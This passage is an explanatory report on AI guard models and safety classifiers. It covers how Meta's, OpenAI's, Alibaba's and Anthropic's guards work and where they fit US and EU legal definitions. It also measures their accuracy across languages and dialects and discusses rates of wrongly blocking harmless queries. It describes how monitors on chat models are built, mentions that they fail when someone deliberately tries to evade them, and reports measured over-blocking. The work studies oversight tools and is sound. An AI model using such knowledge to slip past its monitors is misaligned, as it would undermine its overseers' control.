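| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | a larger model, by pruning | 12 billion | writes "safe" or "unsafe" and category codes | anyone can download it |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models | 20 or 120 billion | reasons in text about a written policy, then gives a label | anyone can download it |
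| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | a written verdict, or labels for each token | anyone can download it |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (Anthropic) | Claude's internal calculations and a separate classifier | not given | whether an exchange looks harmful | Anthropic runs it on its own models |

Llama Guard 4 checks text alone or together with images. By default it looks for 14 kinds of content, from violent crimes to false information about voting, but developers can rewrite the list in the prompt. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says the company optimised the model for English and expects developers to do their own testing in other languages. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) adds that Meta made it by removing parts of a larger model (pruning) and then training what was left.

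Developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard write their own policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to a text at once and get every label right. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier.

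A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every message is slow. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose which messages to send to Safety Reasoner, its similar internal tool. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's compute in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

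Anthropic also combines a check that takes little compute with one that takes more. In its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already produced while processing the conversation. If the result looks suspicious, a stronger classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude, down from 23.7% for the previous version, which used separate classifiers for prompts and answers.

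### How the definitions apply

| Definition | Generative Qwen3Guard | Stream Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, Executive Order 14319 | probably | no | yes |
| LLM, ISO/IEC draft | doubtful | probably not | yes |
| generative AI, California | arguable | probably not | yes |
| EU indicative test for general-purpose models | passes | fails | almost certainly passes |
| general-purpose AI model, Article 3(63) | depends on its remaining abilities | almost certainly not | probably |
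| foundation model, SB 53 | doubtful | no | doubtful |

The two forms of test model C do the same job, but only the Generative form writes its verdict. Even the smallest Generative model passes the EU's indicative test, because the compute used to train Qwen3-0.6B counts towards its total. Whether it is really general depends on which abilities remain after training on more than a million verdicts in a fixed format. Experiments on other fine-tuned classifiers suggest that it would behave like a narrow model but keep much of the knowledge it had before that training.

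OpenAI's guard model comes closest to a general-purpose model because fine-tuning did little damage to its other abilities. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, the larger version averaged 80.9% at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 81.3% for the original gpt-oss model. The smaller version averaged 76.8%, slightly better than its original's 75.7%. A model with such scores very probably took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. OpenAI advises against using the guard model as a chatbot, but tested how safely it behaves as one because anyone with the weights could use it that way.

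That advice doesn't take gpt-oss-safeguard outside Article 3(63), which depends on what a model can do. It matters more under SB 53, which defines a foundation model as one designed for general output, among other criteria. OpenAI designed the model to label content, although a user can change the labelling task completely by writing a new policy.

### Who made the guard and where it runs

Alibaba and OpenAI built their guard models from their own models. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, each guard therefore counts as a version of the model it was built from. If the rule is read literally, this includes even Stream Qwen3Guard.

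Other researchers made PolyGuard by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, which would be very unlikely to take a third of the compute used to train the original model. They therefore take on no provider's duties for the model, even though PolyGuard generates its verdicts as text and Stream Qwen3Guard doesn't.

A training summary would reveal little about how the examples were labelled, which is the most important choice in making a guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba had several Qwen models vote on most of the labels, using a small set of human judgments as a reference. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the guard relabelled some borderline cases as safe. The team then trained stricter and looser versions and marked the examples on which those versions disagreed as "controversial".

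Guards that run only inside a company are harder to classify. Andrš argues that companies can't assume the AI Act exempts models they keep in-house, and a guard that screens every message may be essential to the service the company sells. But the duties for general-purpose models would apply to a guard only if it is itself a general-purpose model. Safety Reasoner might qualify if it resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, though it would probably already be part of another OpenAI model's lifecycle.

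Anthropic's probe hardly counts as a separate model. It works like a two-label head beside Claude's output head, so the same weights produce both the answer and the warning. The stronger classifier is a separate part of the system, but it wouldn't be general-purpose if it can only judge whether an exchange is harmful.

### Safeguards on another model

US purchasing rules and the EU's Code of Practice both mention filters mainly as attachments to a larger model. Under memorandum M-26-04, a federal agency that needs more than the minimum information about an LLM may ask what controls a vendor has added to another company's model, such as classifiers, fine-tuning, system prompts and content filters. Another item on the memorandum's list covers the types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict. Neither item includes error rates, but the list is illustrative, so an agency could ask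 for them.

Filters can matter a great deal for the memo's principle of ideological neutrality. Qwen3Guard has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which Alibaba defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. On Alibaba's own set of such prompts in Chinese, the 8-billion-parameter Generative form scored an F1 of 88.6 in its strict setting, while Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9. Much of this gap probably reflects different policies on what to block. An agency that tested only the chat model for bias would miss the effect of either filter.

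If an agency buys a guard model on its own, the memo's requirements probably apply to the Generative form as an LLM, but not automatically to the Stream form. The reasons for regulating chatbots, such as bias in their answers to factual questions, fit neither form very well.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for systemic-risk models, goes further than the memo. Measure 5.1 lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation. Under Appendix 3.3, providers that sign the Code must test whether their mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has got around them and whether they are likely to become less effective. The more a provider relies on a mitigation to justify releasing the model, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe every safety mitigation and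 its limitations in its report to the AI Office.

Testing a guard together with the chat model makes sense because either can compensate for the other's mistakes. A harmful request that the guard misses may do no damage if the chat model refuses it. But the Code uses "model" to mean a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so it covers a guard only as protection for such a model. It concentrates on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its nearest reference to wrongful blocking is a recital that encourages providers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

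Measure 5.1 also mentions "offering tools for other actors to use", which could include publishing a guard. The provider would then have to test how well the guard reduces the risks of the provider's own model. But if a small company downloads Qwen3Guard and puts it in front of a chatbot built on a Mistral model, neither Alibaba nor Mistral AI has a duty to test that combination. The small company is in the best position to test it, but the AI Act requires this only if the chatbot is a high-risk system. Filtering messages is not itself a listed high-risk use, and a guard would normally be a safety component only in something like a medical device.

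### Accuracy across languages

Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages and dialects. On one set of multilingual prompts, it reports an F1 score of 92.1 in English for the 8-billion-parameter Generative form and an average of 83.9 across 30 less common languages. On the same test, WildGuard, an older open guard, scored 93.9 in English but only 17.3 in Arabic.

Independent researchers got much worse results for Qwen3Guard in African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. Other language models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put them into ten African languages. Removing poor translations left 2,307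 test cases in those languages.

| Model (F1 score) | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
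| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (ordinary chat model) | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |

Qwen3Guard's low score in English suggests that its fixed categories don't match the policies in this test, which cover subjects like misinformation and expert advice. That mismatch doesn't explain why its score halved when the conversations changed language. Translation errors may explain part of the drop, since native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the smaller one when the policy was in an African language.

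The ordinary chat model beat every guard of about the same size in the first two settings. When everything was in an African language, only DynaGuard, which also applies a written policy, did better, scoring 75.4. A small company might therefore get better protection by giving a chat model a written policy than by downloading a guard with fixed categories. It would then be relying on a model that more of the definitions cover.

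*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measures a narrower effect, which is how often a guard changes its verdict when the language changes. Among six guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the rate of changed verdicts exceeded that of a placebo comparison by an average of 0.8 percentage points in French, 2.5 in Turkish, 2.8 in Swahili and 3.2 in Amharic. Amharic was the only language tested with a non-Latin script, so its result may not be due only to the language's rarity. Two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, showed no such effect in any group of languages. The problem seems avoidable, at least for a company that can afford to run a larger model.

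### Dialects

Concerns about dialect predate guard models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The training labels were part of the cause. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

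Newer filters can have the same fault. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the comparison prompts. Typing errors of a similar size did not explain the gap. The effect varied, with almost no difference for Indian English. Another filter missed slightly more harmful prompts when they were in dialect. These were text filters for image generators, so the numbers may not apply to Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard.

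Misreading a dialect also matters when researchers use guards to grade other models. Abdelnasser and colleagues wrote 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties to compare the safety of Arabic chat models. They checked the guards against human judgments before using them to grade the answers. Without that check, an apparent difference in safety between two chat models could have come from the guard's errors.

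### Wrongful blocking and disagreement

A guard can look cautious in one test and permissive in another. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards and finds that Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. But ShieldGemma blocked nothing when *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested it on harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to manipulate a model. When the prompts had three such words, Qwen3Guard blocked 4 of 113, Llama Guard 4 blocked 3 and IBM's Granite guard blocked 12. *Safety Reconstructed* also introduces a competing guard, so its comparison is not fully independent.

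Adding documents to a prompt can change a guard's verdict too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) tested this by adding retrieved text to 1,569 safe questions, as a search-based chatbot would. The guards changed their verdicts on about 14% of the questions. Most of the changes corrected a mistake, but about a third turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A company that tests a guard on questions alone may therefore misjudge how the guard will behave in the finished product.

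Anthropic reports a much lower rate in actual use, with its system refusing 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares refusal rates for four versions of the system during each version's first week in service, a more realistic test than invented prompts. Even when the overall rate is low, the rate can be much higher for a small group of users, such as speakers of a particular dialect or biologists with legitimate questions about dangerous organisms.

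Guards also disagree about which content is harmful. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had three guards judge the same chatbot answers. Llama Guard flagged 14% of them, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Their agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. At these flagging rates, a κ of 0.47 means ShieldGemma and WildGuard agreed on roughly 84% of the answers, compared with about 70% expected by chance. Both would have flagged about 10% of the answers, and only one of them another 16%.

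Some of this disagreement reflects different policies. Alibaba lets users treat controversial content as either unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting), and the better setting depends on the test. On one set of English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Generative form scored 91.4 with the strict setting and 76.0 with the loose one. On another, it scored 68.8 and 81.3, respectively. A single score is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which policy the test applied.

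All guard models can also fail when someone deliberately tries to get past them.

### Should guard models have their own duties?

The case for separate duties is that a published guard can end up in many products whose developers never test it properly. If it misreads Swahili or African American English, all those products may share the fault. Users may see only a refusal and be unable to tell whether the guard or the chat model caused it. A faulty guard can also affect other models, because developers use guards to provide rewards in training and to grade safety tests.

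However, new duties could discourage companies from releasing guards at all. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard with help from ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up to build shared safety tools. According to Maginative, ROOST wants to spare smaller platforms from having to build everything themselves. If free guards disappeared, some of those platforms would probably use a crude word filter or nothing. Researchers would also lose out, since most of the tests above relied on guards that anyone could download.

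This objection is convincing against applying all the duties of a general-purpose model provider to guards, since those duties would do little for someone whose harmless question a guard has blocked. It is weaker against requiring developers to publish a guard's policy and how often it blocks harmless text or misses harmful text in each language they claim to support. Alibaba already publishes F1 scores for many languages, so the extra work would be modest for a large company. Volunteers and small research groups could be exempt, or could state which languages they had not tested.

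The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent, since it requires most online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. That duty falls on the company using the tool, which knows its users and can test the guard together with the chat model. A similar rule for large chatbot services would also cover unpublished guards. A duty that applied only to published guards would give developers a reason to keep them private, where outsiders can't test them.
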